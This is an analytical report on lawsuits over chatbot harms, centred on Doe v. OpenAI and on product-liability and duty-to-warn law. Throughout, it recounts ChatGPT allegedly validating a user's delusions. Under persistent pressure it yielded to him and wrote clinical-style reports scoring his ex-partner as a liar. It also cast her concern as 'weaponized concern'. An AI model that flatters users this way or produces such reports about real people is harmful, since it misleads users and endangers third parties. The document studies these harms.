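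In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by email that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", and that its assessment changed only after "thousands of hours" of his input. If that is right, ChatGPT disagreed with him at first, and his persistence changed its replies. This would fit the way long conversations and stored memories feed a user's claims back into later replies, though only the logs could confirm it.

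He also asked ChatGPT to assess Doe, and it produced dozens of reports in the style of a psychological evaluation. One described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Another gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. A third rated her on twelve kinds of behaviour, including truthfulness. Doe later told OpenAI that one report had scored her 31.2 out of 120, or 26%. The reports were based only on his side of the breakup. Some named a citation style that does not exist, and the reports were presented as the work of an analytical system operating at a level of $3,000 an hour. He sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

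On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company told him it had reviewed the account carefully and was upholding its decision. The next day it wrote again to say it had deactivated the account incorrectly, apologised, and restored his access. Doe alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team decided to restore the account.

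She also alleges that the account this person reviewed contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Her evidence is a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored his access. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers use the same screenshot to argue that he got worse after the restoration. OpenAI's records would show whether the conversation started before or after the review, but without them the screenshot is weak evidence that the reviewer ignored it.

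The classifier may have been wrong about weapons. The files the man listed in an email to OpenAI included several about mothers with sleep apnoea supposedly suffocating 400 million unborn babies every night. Writing about mass asphyxiation might trigger such a classifier even if the writer had no interest in weapons. A reviewer who checked only whether he was planning an attack could have correctly cleared him and still missed his fixation on the woman.

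Within days of regaining access, the man emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to demand his paid subscription back and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The company replied with instructions for logging in to the correct account. He then wrote that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was producing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. OpenAI restored the subscription. If the emails are genuine, they are stronger evidence against the company than the automated weapons flag, because they gave its staff both signs that the man was disturbed and the name of a particular woman.

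On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified the man as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the scored report, said the harassment had gone on for seven months and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it, but she heard nothing more. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited harassment and the rating of people by their social behaviour or personal traits, so OpenAI would not have needed to predict violence to enforce them.

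The threats became explicit over the following weeks. In a voicemail on New Year's Eve, he warned that she did not have much time to get away with her legs intact. The same day he had ChatGPT encode a message saying she had disappeared, and he sent it to her and members of her family. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, so it reached no verdict. On 8 April it ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time. Dupré reported that, according to one of Doe's lawyers, he had threatened Doe again since then.

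After Doe sued, OpenAI said that it was reviewing her filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It added that it had kept improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and calm conversations. In that statement, OpenAI did not explain why it had restored the account in August or what became of Doe's report in November. Doe is asking for punitive damages and an order stopping ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Her legal claims include negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person likely to use it dangerously. She had also asked OpenAI for information from the user's transcripts that might help her protect herself, but Dupré reported that the company had so far only suspended the accounts.

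OpenAI acted differently in another case involving a former partner. It alerted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida who had used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, rape and murder of his ex-girlfriend (Lopez, 2026, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*). Zhou pleaded guilty (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*) and received eight years' probation. A system built to look for violence should detect a plan to kill someone. The reports about Doe contained scores and clinical vocabulary, and someone looking for a planned attack might have overlooked them.

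### Futurism's collection of cases

In February 2026 the news site Futurism reported that its journalists had identified at least ten cases in which ChatGPT or another chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, and domestic abuse, harassment or stalking followed. For a related article, *Poison Tongue*, they spoke to more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key part in the end of their marriages or long relationships. Nearly all were going through a divorce, and many were fighting over custody.

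Former partners are often the best witnesses to such a change because they saw it happen at home. But they may also have strong reasons to believe that a chatbot turned someone against them, and a person in a custody dispute has an incentive to present the other parent as deluded. Chat logs can correct for some of this bias if a reporter obtains them, but a log starts when the user begins typing, so it lacks the history of the relationship.

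Ten cases also can't show how common this harm is. OpenAI estimates, according to a WIRED report cited by Court Watch, that around 560,000 people a week may exchange messages with ChatGPT that indicate mania or psychosis. Ten cases could mean that harm to others is very rare, or that journalists have found only a tiny part of it. The collection also has no comparison group. Men stalked former partners long before chatbots existed, and some of the men in the collection might have done so without one. Any cases in which a chatbot talked a man out of going to his ex-wife's house would be missing, because nobody would have had a reason to tell a reporter.

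The collection is better evidence that the pattern extends beyond one man and can end in domestic abuse as well as the stalking of a near stranger.

### A named victim and a harmful document

The school attackers and the would-be assassin described earlier wrote to chatbots about targets who did not know the conversations existed, but Doe knew about the man's conversations because he told her. Months before his arrest, she could name him, attach his emails and explain what he was doing. A provider that receives a complaint like hers has to check a specific claim about a specific account, and does not have to work out from the text alone whether the user is writing fiction. This is much easier than searching millions of conversations for a future attacker.

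A real person's name in the conversation also makes it less likely that the user is only fantasizing. Someone who asks for a story about a cruel ex-girlfriend may just want fiction, but someone who gives a real woman's full name and asks for a numerical rating of her honesty is asking for a judgement about her. He may want it only for himself, as most people who complain to a chatbot about a former partner probably do.

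The gradual escalation makes stalking harder to detect. In Dadig's case the first steps were an odd photograph and an unannounced visit, and in Doe's they were long, strange emails. OpenAI required imminent danger for a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case, and few of these acts would meet that threshold. Stalking laws deal with this by looking at a course of conduct, in which acts that seem minor separately become a crime together. A reviewer who looks at one flagged conversation at a time cannot consider the acts together.

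In both cases the chatbot's reported replies also gave the man a way to discount what women were telling him. Dadig's critics became "haters" whose anger proved that he mattered. Doe's plea that her former boyfriend see a professional became "weaponized concern", and the reports described her behavior as "projection" and "gaslighting", terms people often use for what abusers do. A man who accepts this takes every further objection as confirmation of his view, so the people best placed to change his mind lose their influence over him. Unlike flattery about a business idea, this flattery came at another person's expense.

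The reports about Doe differ from almost everything in the earlier cases because the text itself was the means of harm. A plaintiff who blames a chatbot's stories for a shooting has to show that they changed what the shooter believed or was willing to do. But when a man sends a woman's clients a document that calls her a liar and an abuser, it harms her as they read it. He still chose to send it, and he could have written something similar himself. Doe argues that he could not have produced such authoritative-looking documents at that volume and speed, which is plausible and could be checked against OpenAI's records. Her argument does not cover the voicemails and the texted threat, since he needed no chatbot for those.

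A provider could have its model refuse to diagnose or score private people by name, much as Doe requests. But this would make the model less helpful to people on the other side of the same kind of relationship. A woman trying to leave a controlling husband may describe his behaviour to a chatbot and ask whether it is abuse, and she needs a clear answer, even though the model again has only one side's account. A narrower rule might let the model discuss behaviour and suggest where to get help, but not issue scores, diagnoses or anything laid out as a professional report. This would have blocked most of the documents that Doe describes, and the woman asking for advice would lose little.

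### Research on misogyny and partner abuse

Researchers have only begun to study this. In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 covered only the chatbot Replika, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and five were peer-reviewed. Only one explicitly treated the harm it found as violence against women. The team also found four recent policy reports on the subject.

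McGlynn and colleagues conclude that AI researchers have failed to recognise these harms as harms. The small share of relevant studies, about half of one per cent, is weak evidence for this by itself, because it depends on how widely the team searched. The finding that 11 of the 12 relevant studies did not call the behaviour violence against women is better evidence. A more practical problem is that most of the data predates the memory features and the version of ChatGPT that Doe blames, so even a careful reader of all 12 studies would learn little about the products in her case or Dadig's.

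The team classifies abuse involving chatbots by what the chatbot does. The chatbot may start the abuse itself, for instance by sending a user unwanted sexual messages, help a user abuse someone else, act out abuse with the user in role-play, or make abuse seem normal by agreeing with misogynistic statements or failing to challenge them. Dadig's case, as prosecutors describe it, involves both help and normalising, because ChatGPT advised him on where to find women and told him that the hostility he met was a good sign. Doe's case does not fit neatly into the category of help, which the team defines as advice, tools and encouragement, because ChatGPT allegedly wrote the abusive material.

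These counts and categories describe the research and the kinds of harm, but they don't measure how often a chatbot sides with an abusive partner or repeats ideas from the manosphere, the loose network of websites and influencers that blames women and feminism for men's troubles. In the nearest evidence, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters preferred replies that agreed with mistaken moral and interpersonal claims. This suggests there is pressure on chatbots to agree when a man complains unfairly about a woman, but the claims were not specifically about women, and the voters were comparing single replies rather than using a chatbot for months. A direct test would give several models the same relationship dispute, told once by a controlling partner and once by the person he controls, and count how often each model sided with whoever was typing.

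McGlynn and colleagues place much of the responsibility on design and company policy. They argue that training on users' approval inclines chatbots to agree with users, and they think training on misogynistic chats probably makes a model more misogynistic. They base the second claim on providers' public documents, not experiments, and the effect would depend on which chats a provider uses and what it filters out. Their evidence on company policies is firmer. OpenAI's published guidelines, as the team quotes them, told the model not to engage in gratuitous abuse or harassment of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, forbids stalking and harassment but does not explain how the model would recognise a request that enables them, and it makes the user responsible for the output. The team also found that some companies do not actively search for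 violations, so a woman whose stalker uses one of their chatbots has to discover the misuse and report it herself.

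## The view that the chatbot is a defective product

Doe's lawyers blame OpenAI's staff for restoring a dangerous man's account and then not acting on her report about him. They also argue that ChatGPT was badly designed, regardless of what the staff knew. The estate of Suzanne Adams likewise blames design decisions in GPT-4o, according to Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that has brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI with other firms, takes the same approach. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model behind Character.AI's chatbots is a defective product.

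A February 2026 order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped twelve suits, including the Adams estate's, for joint handling. Most of the other suits concern harm to the users themselves. Eight American states sued OpenAI separately in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, but they also allege that ChatGPT makes people dependent on it through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion.

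The argument for this view is that a company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them are delusional or obsessed with a former partner, even if it can't tell which ones. It also decides how readily its model agrees with all of them. If that agreement makes a few users more dangerous, the company can reduce the danger in advance without reading anyone's conversations, while the eventual victims can do nothing about it. Soelberg is the clearest example. A search for violent language might have missed him, but a model could have declined to confirm that he was being poisoned without anyone first identifying him as dangerous.

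### Two tests for a design defect

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, California's Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect.

- Consumer expectations: the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
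- Risk against benefit: the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users.

Under the second test, once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

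Doe relies on both tests in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Her lawyers say an ordinary consumer would not expect a tool sold as helpful and safe to reinforce delusions or accept false claims about real people. They also say the risks of this behavior outweighed any benefit, and that OpenAI had safer designs available.

The expectations test fits chatbots poorly. Most people have a settled idea of what a car should do in a slow collision, but some expect a chatbot to correct them and others expect it to play along. Consumers may also come to expect sycophancy as it becomes better known, and providers could then pass the test more easily without improving the product. The dispute is therefore likely to be about risks and benefits, and about what each safer design would take away from ordinary users.

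### The features and their alternatives

The petition for joint handling lists five features: a memory that collects intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, affirmation of the user's emotions, pressure to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. Doe's lawyers add a sixth, a shift away from refusing outright.

To address validation, they propose restoring a rule they say OpenAI once had, under which the model rejected false premises. Where the facts are easy to check, the rule would do ordinary users little harm, as when ChatGPT declines to agree that 400 million unborn babies suffocate every night. Claims about private life are harder to check. A suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then wrote a plan for murdering him. A woman whose husband really does abuse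 her might type many of the same opening messages, so it would be safer for the model to take such an account seriously without declaring it true. Novelists would need an exception, since their premises are fictional, but a user with a real grievance could claim that exception too.

In the design claim, Doe criticises ChatGPT's memory but does not name a safer version. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from storing accusations against private people, so that a grievance from March did not affect a reply in May. But people who use ChatGPT for support would then have to explain a painful situation again in each new conversation. The filter might also delete a fictional villain's motive that a novelist wanted ChatGPT to remember.

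A less humanlike manner might help users remember that no person is replying, but it would also give some less comfort to people who are lonely or awake at night. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, said that supportive qualities can have unintended side effects and that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. That is a good argument for letting users choose a tone, but not for making the warmest one the default. A colder tone would not have helped Doe much, because the reports about her got their force from their clinical style. To prevent such reports, her lawyers propose that the model decline to characterise real people by name. Unless OpenAI limited the rule to private individuals, it would also block biographers and anyone asking about a politician.

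A more technical remedy for long sessions is to start a fresh conversation, which removes the model's earlier sympathetic replies from its input, although memory may bring some back. A novelist on chapter thirty could continue in a new window with a summary, but an abrupt ending could be dangerous for someone who is suicidal, so length alone is a poor reason to end a conversation. Doe's lawyers propose ending conversations that show paranoia, fixation on an identifiable person or signs of real danger. How much this would disrupt other users depends on how accurately OpenAI can recognise such conversations.

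The charge about refusals is more specific because it rests on OpenAI's own rules. According to Doe's complaint, guidelines from July 2022 required the model to refuse requests involving harassment, violence or self-harm outright. In May 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, instead directed the model to stay in the conversation, including on mental health. A revision in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from the list of forbidden content. Doe's lawyers want OpenAI to restore outright refusals and point out that it still uses hard stops to protect copyright.

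The history has gaps. The 2022 guidelines predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November, so the plaintiffs have to show that the public product ever behaved that way. The later changes they quote mostly concern people in distress, for whom a flat refusal may be the wrong response. Recognising a passage from a published book is also much easier than recognising a dangerous obsession. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT still refused many of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests. Her case suggests a different alternative, a chatbot that ends the conversation after several refusals about violence, so that the user cannot keep rewording the request. A crime novelist would sometimes trigger the limit and lose an afternoon's work, but that seems acceptable if the limit prevented serious harm.

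### The update OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best public evidence that a provider can change how agreeable its model is. According to OpenAI, its standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

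A plaintiff can argue from this that a less agreeable design existed and that OpenAI could bring it back within a day. OpenAI can answer that users liked the update, which counts as a benefit, and that it was available for only a few days. Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for months before the killing in August 2025, and most of the harassment Doe describes came after the rollback, so the withdrawn update can't explain either case by itself. These plaintiffs have to show that ordinary GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored as the more balanced version, was also defective.

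Fortune (2025) reported at the time of the rollback that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. An alternative design can be feasible even if it is difficult, but the jury would have to decide what OpenAI could have built when the user was talking to the chatbot.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had fallen short in recognising signs of delusion, and that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2025 that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80%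 fewer GPT-5 responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break, parental controls and a system for estimating whether a user is under 18. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

These improvements came too late to help Suzanne Adams. OpenAI measured the percentages itself, and they cover only how its model responds to users in distress. They don't cover a calm user who wants the chatbot to agree that his ex-wife is a liar.

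### Warnings, and victims who never used the product

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a hidden danger. Such a warning is about the product and goes to everyone, whereas the duty to warn discussed earlier concerns one dangerous person and a potential victim. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, say OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency. Doe's lawyers say neither users nor the people they target could have known that ChatGPT would validate false beliefs about a real person. They argue that a warning would have helped users, third parties and OpenAI notice the danger sooner.

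The claim about warnings is weaker than the design claim. A man who dismissed Doe's plea to see a professional would probably have ignored a notice under the text box. Doe already suspected the chatbot by July 2025, when she urged him to stop relying on it. A warning might do more for relatives who can't understand why someone has changed, if it reached them.

The Adams case was the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Product law has long allowed bystanders to sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court let people in an oncoming car bring a strict liability claim over an alleged defect in the car that hit them. It reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they can't inspect the product or choose a safer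 one. Adams was in a similar position, since she had no say in how her son's chatbot replied to him.

This view is harder to apply to Soelberg, who chose to attack, than to a defective car, which can hit someone without its driver wanting it to. Doe's lawyers answer that seeking validation and holding long conversations are foreseeable uses of ChatGPT, and that its replies were a substantial factor in what followed. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in her case, told Daily Journal that the causal link was "very attenuated". Nathan Mubasher, another lawyer the paper consulted, thought the claim about the clinical-style reports was the most viable of the complaint's new theories.

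Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* argues that the chatbot's design convinced him to kill his mother and himself. If the chatbot's tendency to agree with users is the hazard, both Soelberg and his mother can be its victims. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause his estate's case in favour of the Adams estate's suit in state court, because one suit centres on his suicide and the other on her killing.

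### Whether a chatbot is a product

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that strict liability covers tangible products, not services, and argues that California should extend it to social media. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that it is unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service. The California ruling he cites is weak support, though, because it dates from 1984 and concerned a tax on software delivered on punch cards.

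Newer rulings are mixed. In 2023 a California court dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook connects its users and so resembles a service. That year a federal court examined each disputed function of social media platforms separately instead of classifying whole platforms. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge let a claim over the Uber app proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product. That is an easy test to meet, and trial-court rulings of this kind set no precedent. A federal judge in Florida has let a design claim against Character.AI proceed. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software.

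The reasoning about Facebook doesn't apply well to ChatGPT, which generates its replies and doesn't connect users to one another. OpenAI also supplies the same model to millions of people, much as a manufacturer does. But it keeps running and changing the model after people sign up, which looks more like providing a service.

OpenAI could also argue that the suits are about words, and courts have been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Florida judge dealt with this by separating the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. This distinction works well for memory or session length but is harder to apply to validation, where the messages themselves are the evidence of a bad design. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they object to a tendency across many conversations, which OpenAI's training can strengthen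 or weaken, and not to any particular opinion.

If courts decide that ChatGPT is not a product, a plaintiff can still claim that OpenAI designed it carelessly. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), one of Tech Justice Law's cases, brings the design and warning claims in both strict liability and negligence. A negligent design claim can succeed, as it did in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. Because a negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, OpenAI's decision to release the April update despite its testers' doubts could matter more in a case involving that version.

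### Proving a defect when replies vary

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence in which its chatbot told Soelberg that his mother had betrayed him. To show why the usual tests for a defective product may not fit, National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that generative AI systems are "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". The same model can also reply differently to two users, or to one user on different days.

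Plaintiffs can measure a defect as a rate. Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations in which a simulated user thinks a relative is poisoning him. The existing model confirms his belief in 300 of them, and an alternative does so in 60. If the alternative fails only where the existing model also fails, it prevents 240 of the 300 failures, or 80%. That would be good evidence of a safer design, even if nobody could explain why the model produced particular words.

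Plaintiffs would also have to show causation. If the false confirmation made the difference in only 40% of the attacks that followed one, the safer model would have prevented about 32% of those attacks (0.8 × 0.4). Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that their account is more likely than not, so even a large improvement in the design might not win a case without evidence about that particular user. All these figures are invented, and no public study estimates how often a false confirmation makes the difference.

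The approach also works less well when the chatbot did not flatter the user. In the Florida State case, one complaint alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" between the gunman's messages or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, replies that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. The plaintiff is in effect asking for a detector that the product lacked. She would have to show that such a detector could have identified the gunman without also blocking large numbers of students with innocent questions.

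OpenAI can also blame the user for the replies he got, since Doe's former boyfriend says the chatbot contradicted him at first and stopped only because he kept pressing. Doe's lawyers can reply that a man with a fixed delusion will predictably keep pressing, so a chatbot that contradicts him for an hour but stops after months fails the users most likely to test it. OpenAI's logs could show whether the replies changed after an update or only as he sent more messages.

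## The view that a provider who knows of a danger must act on it

The Tumbler Ridge families, the province of British Columbia and Jane Doe argue that once a company knows a particular user is dangerous, and can shut that user out or alert somebody, it must take reasonable steps to protect the people at risk. This argument is separate from their complaints about ChatGPT's design and depends on what OpenAI's staff had learned. Weichel reported that the province's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" and that OpenAI "assumed the risk" of staying silent.

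The argument is strongest where the provider has information that the potential victims lack. OpenAI employees had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations by the summer of 2025, while the children at the school had no way of learning about them. The company had already decided to close the account, so a referral would not have required a new search of anyone's private chats, and a phone call would have taken very little effort. Doe had told OpenAI who she was and what her former boyfriend was doing to her. Only OpenAI could check what else he was using ChatGPT for, or stop him from using his account.

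Under American law, knowing of a danger and being able to help easily usually doesn't create a duty to act. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a decision of California's Supreme Court, Justice Kruger (2021) gave the example of a person who comes across someone drowning and generally has no legal duty to help. The rule leaves people free to decide whether to help a stranger, and it spares courts from deciding which of fifty bystanders who did nothing should be liable. The plaintiffs therefore need an exception, and the best known one arose from a killing in California in 1969.

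### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. According to the court's opinion, he did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist decided that Poddar should be confined and notified the campus police. Officers detained him, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

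Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who realises, or ought to realise, that a patient is likely to attack someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. Lior (2026) notes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that mental health professionals were significantly concerned because the duty went beyond giving warnings.

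The therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that his relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to act, because a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim can do so. It compared therapists to doctors, who may have to warn the people around a patient with an infectious disease. The judges accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality but decided that protecting another person from danger took priority.

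The parents also sued the campus police, and that part of the ruling helps OpenAI. The officers knew about the threat and had questioned and briefly held Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff and no duty to warn her. Knowing about the danger and having some control over Poddar were therefore not enough to create a duty.

A plaintiff who relies on Tarasoff has to show that a provider is more like the therapist than the police officers in that case. OpenAI rejects the comparison with a therapist altogether. One argument for the comparison is that a user may confide in a chatbot for months, and the provider keeps the record. But a therapist is trained to assess the patient and meets him in person, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only read what the user typed.

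Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he killed a boy within a day. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Since an amendment in 2013, a therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

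Even for therapists, the duty to warn or protect varies between American states. Lior counts 29 that impose it, 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that recognise no such duty in any form.

### The two-step test and other routes to a duty

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, three athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach, Marc Gitelman, that took place when they were teenagers. They alleged that USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, temporarily suspended him after learning of the allegations but let him coach at its competitions for several more months before banning him. They also sued the US Olympic Committee, which oversees the national governing bodies.

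Kruger set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether a special relationship or some other circumstance gives the defendant a duty to protect the plaintiff. If so, it asks whether policy considerations count against imposing the duty in that kind of case. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how much moral blame the defendant bears, and what burden the duty would impose. The court rejected the athletes' argument that such considerations could create a duty by themselves. British Columbia therefore can't establish a duty in California merely by showing that the danger was obvious and that a phone call would have taken little effort.

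An appeal court had found that USA Taekwondo could control Gitelman, because it had registered him as a coach, disciplined him and eventually barred him. The Supreme Court approved the appeal court's method without deciding whether that court had applied it correctly. OpenAI also registers users, enforces rules and closes accounts. But Gitelman needed his registration to coach at the competitions, whereas a user can attack a school without a ChatGPT account. A court may therefore find OpenAI's control over its chatbot insufficient where the user did the harm by other means.

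The second step can defeat a claim even when the parties have a special relationship. In an earlier case that Kruger discusses, a man hurt in a gang-related shooting sued the owner of the mobile-home park where he lived. California's Supreme Court held that landlords have no duty to turn away people they believe to be gang members, because such a duty would lead to arbitrary discrimination and probably wouldn't prevent these injuries. OpenAI could make a similar argument about users whom a classifier flags, but it would be less persuasive about users whom the company's own reviewers had judged dangerous.

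Plaintiffs do not need to prove a special relationship if they show that the defendant created or increased the risk. Kruger explains that the court looks at the defendant's "entire conduct", without separating acts from omissions. The families' lawyers can therefore treat ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's silence as parts of one careless course of conduct. If the replies did not make the attacker more dangerous, however, it is much harder to show that OpenAI breached a duty by staying silent.

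A company can also take on a duty by starting to protect people and doing so carelessly, which lawyers call a negligent undertaking. In September 2026, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that the company's Intelligence & Investigations team and legal department "work continuously to identify potential warning signals", according to MobileSyrup. That supports the claim that OpenAI had taken on the task, but a plaintiff normally also has to show that the careless effort increased the danger or that someone relied on it. If a lifeguard starts a rescue and then gives up, the swimmer may be worse off because others on the beach left the rescue to the lifeguard. It is less obvious that OpenAI's monitoring left anyone worse off.

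Doe also sues for negligent entrustment. The standard example is lending a car to a friend you know is drunk. Doe's lawyers, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, say that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access". OpenAI can object that the doctrine was made for physical things such as cars and guns. A court that applied it to a chatbot would still have to decide whether the user did harm with the chatbot, as a drunk driver does with a car.

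### How a Canadian court might decide

OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia. It argues that much of the evidence about causation is there, along with police, school and mental health witnesses whom a California court can't compel to testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Sharma, the province's attorney general, says the province sued in the United States because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the user. A Canadian court may still have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew. The parents of Maya Gebala, whom the attacker shot three times, sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of planning for a mass-casualty attack, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents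 of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

Canadian courts start with a more open question than California's. They ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough to make a duty fair, and then whether wider policy reasons weigh against one. But they too hesitate to require people to control others. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman injured by a guest who drove home drunk.

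Canadian law treats bars differently and can hold one responsible when a customer drives away drunk and injures someone. The Supreme Court explained the difference partly by the bar's ability to monitor how much customers drink and its profit from serving them. OpenAI also earns money from its users and monitors some of what they do, so the comparison helps the families. But licensing laws had long set out what bars must do about drunk customers, while no comparable law specified when OpenAI had to report a user in 2025. The link between alcohol and bad driving is also much better established than the link between a chatbot's replies and a shooting.

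Canadian law may be somewhat more flexible about victims who can't be identified in advance. In 1998 an Ontario court held the Toronto police liable to a woman they had not warned about a serial rapist. The police could not have known he would choose her, but they knew he attacked women in a particular kind of apartment in her neighbourhood. The case only partly supports a claim against a private company, because the police have a public duty to protect people.

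According to *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, in the legal newsletter kylaleelawyer, someone who creates or controls a source of danger can have a duty to warn people foreseeably at risk, but no Canadian court has applied this to a technology company that identified a threatening user. The newsletter also notes that British Columbia's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what families can recover for the death of a child, which gives the parents a practical reason to sue in California. The province wants to recover its own costs, including the cost of a new school, so it would have to show that OpenAI's duty extended to those costs as well as to the people in the building.

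### A named woman and an unnamed school

The two cases call for different legal arguments, although in both OpenAI closed an account and employees reviewed what the user had written.

Doe easily meets the requirement of an identifiable victim, since she gave OpenAI her name and the man's. But her case might have failed the other requirement of California's test for therapists, a serious threat. When she wrote on 13 November, she reported months of harassment and humiliating documents, but the explicit threats against her came later. Unless the chat logs contained a serious threat that a reviewer saw, a therapist with the same information might not have been liable under the statute.

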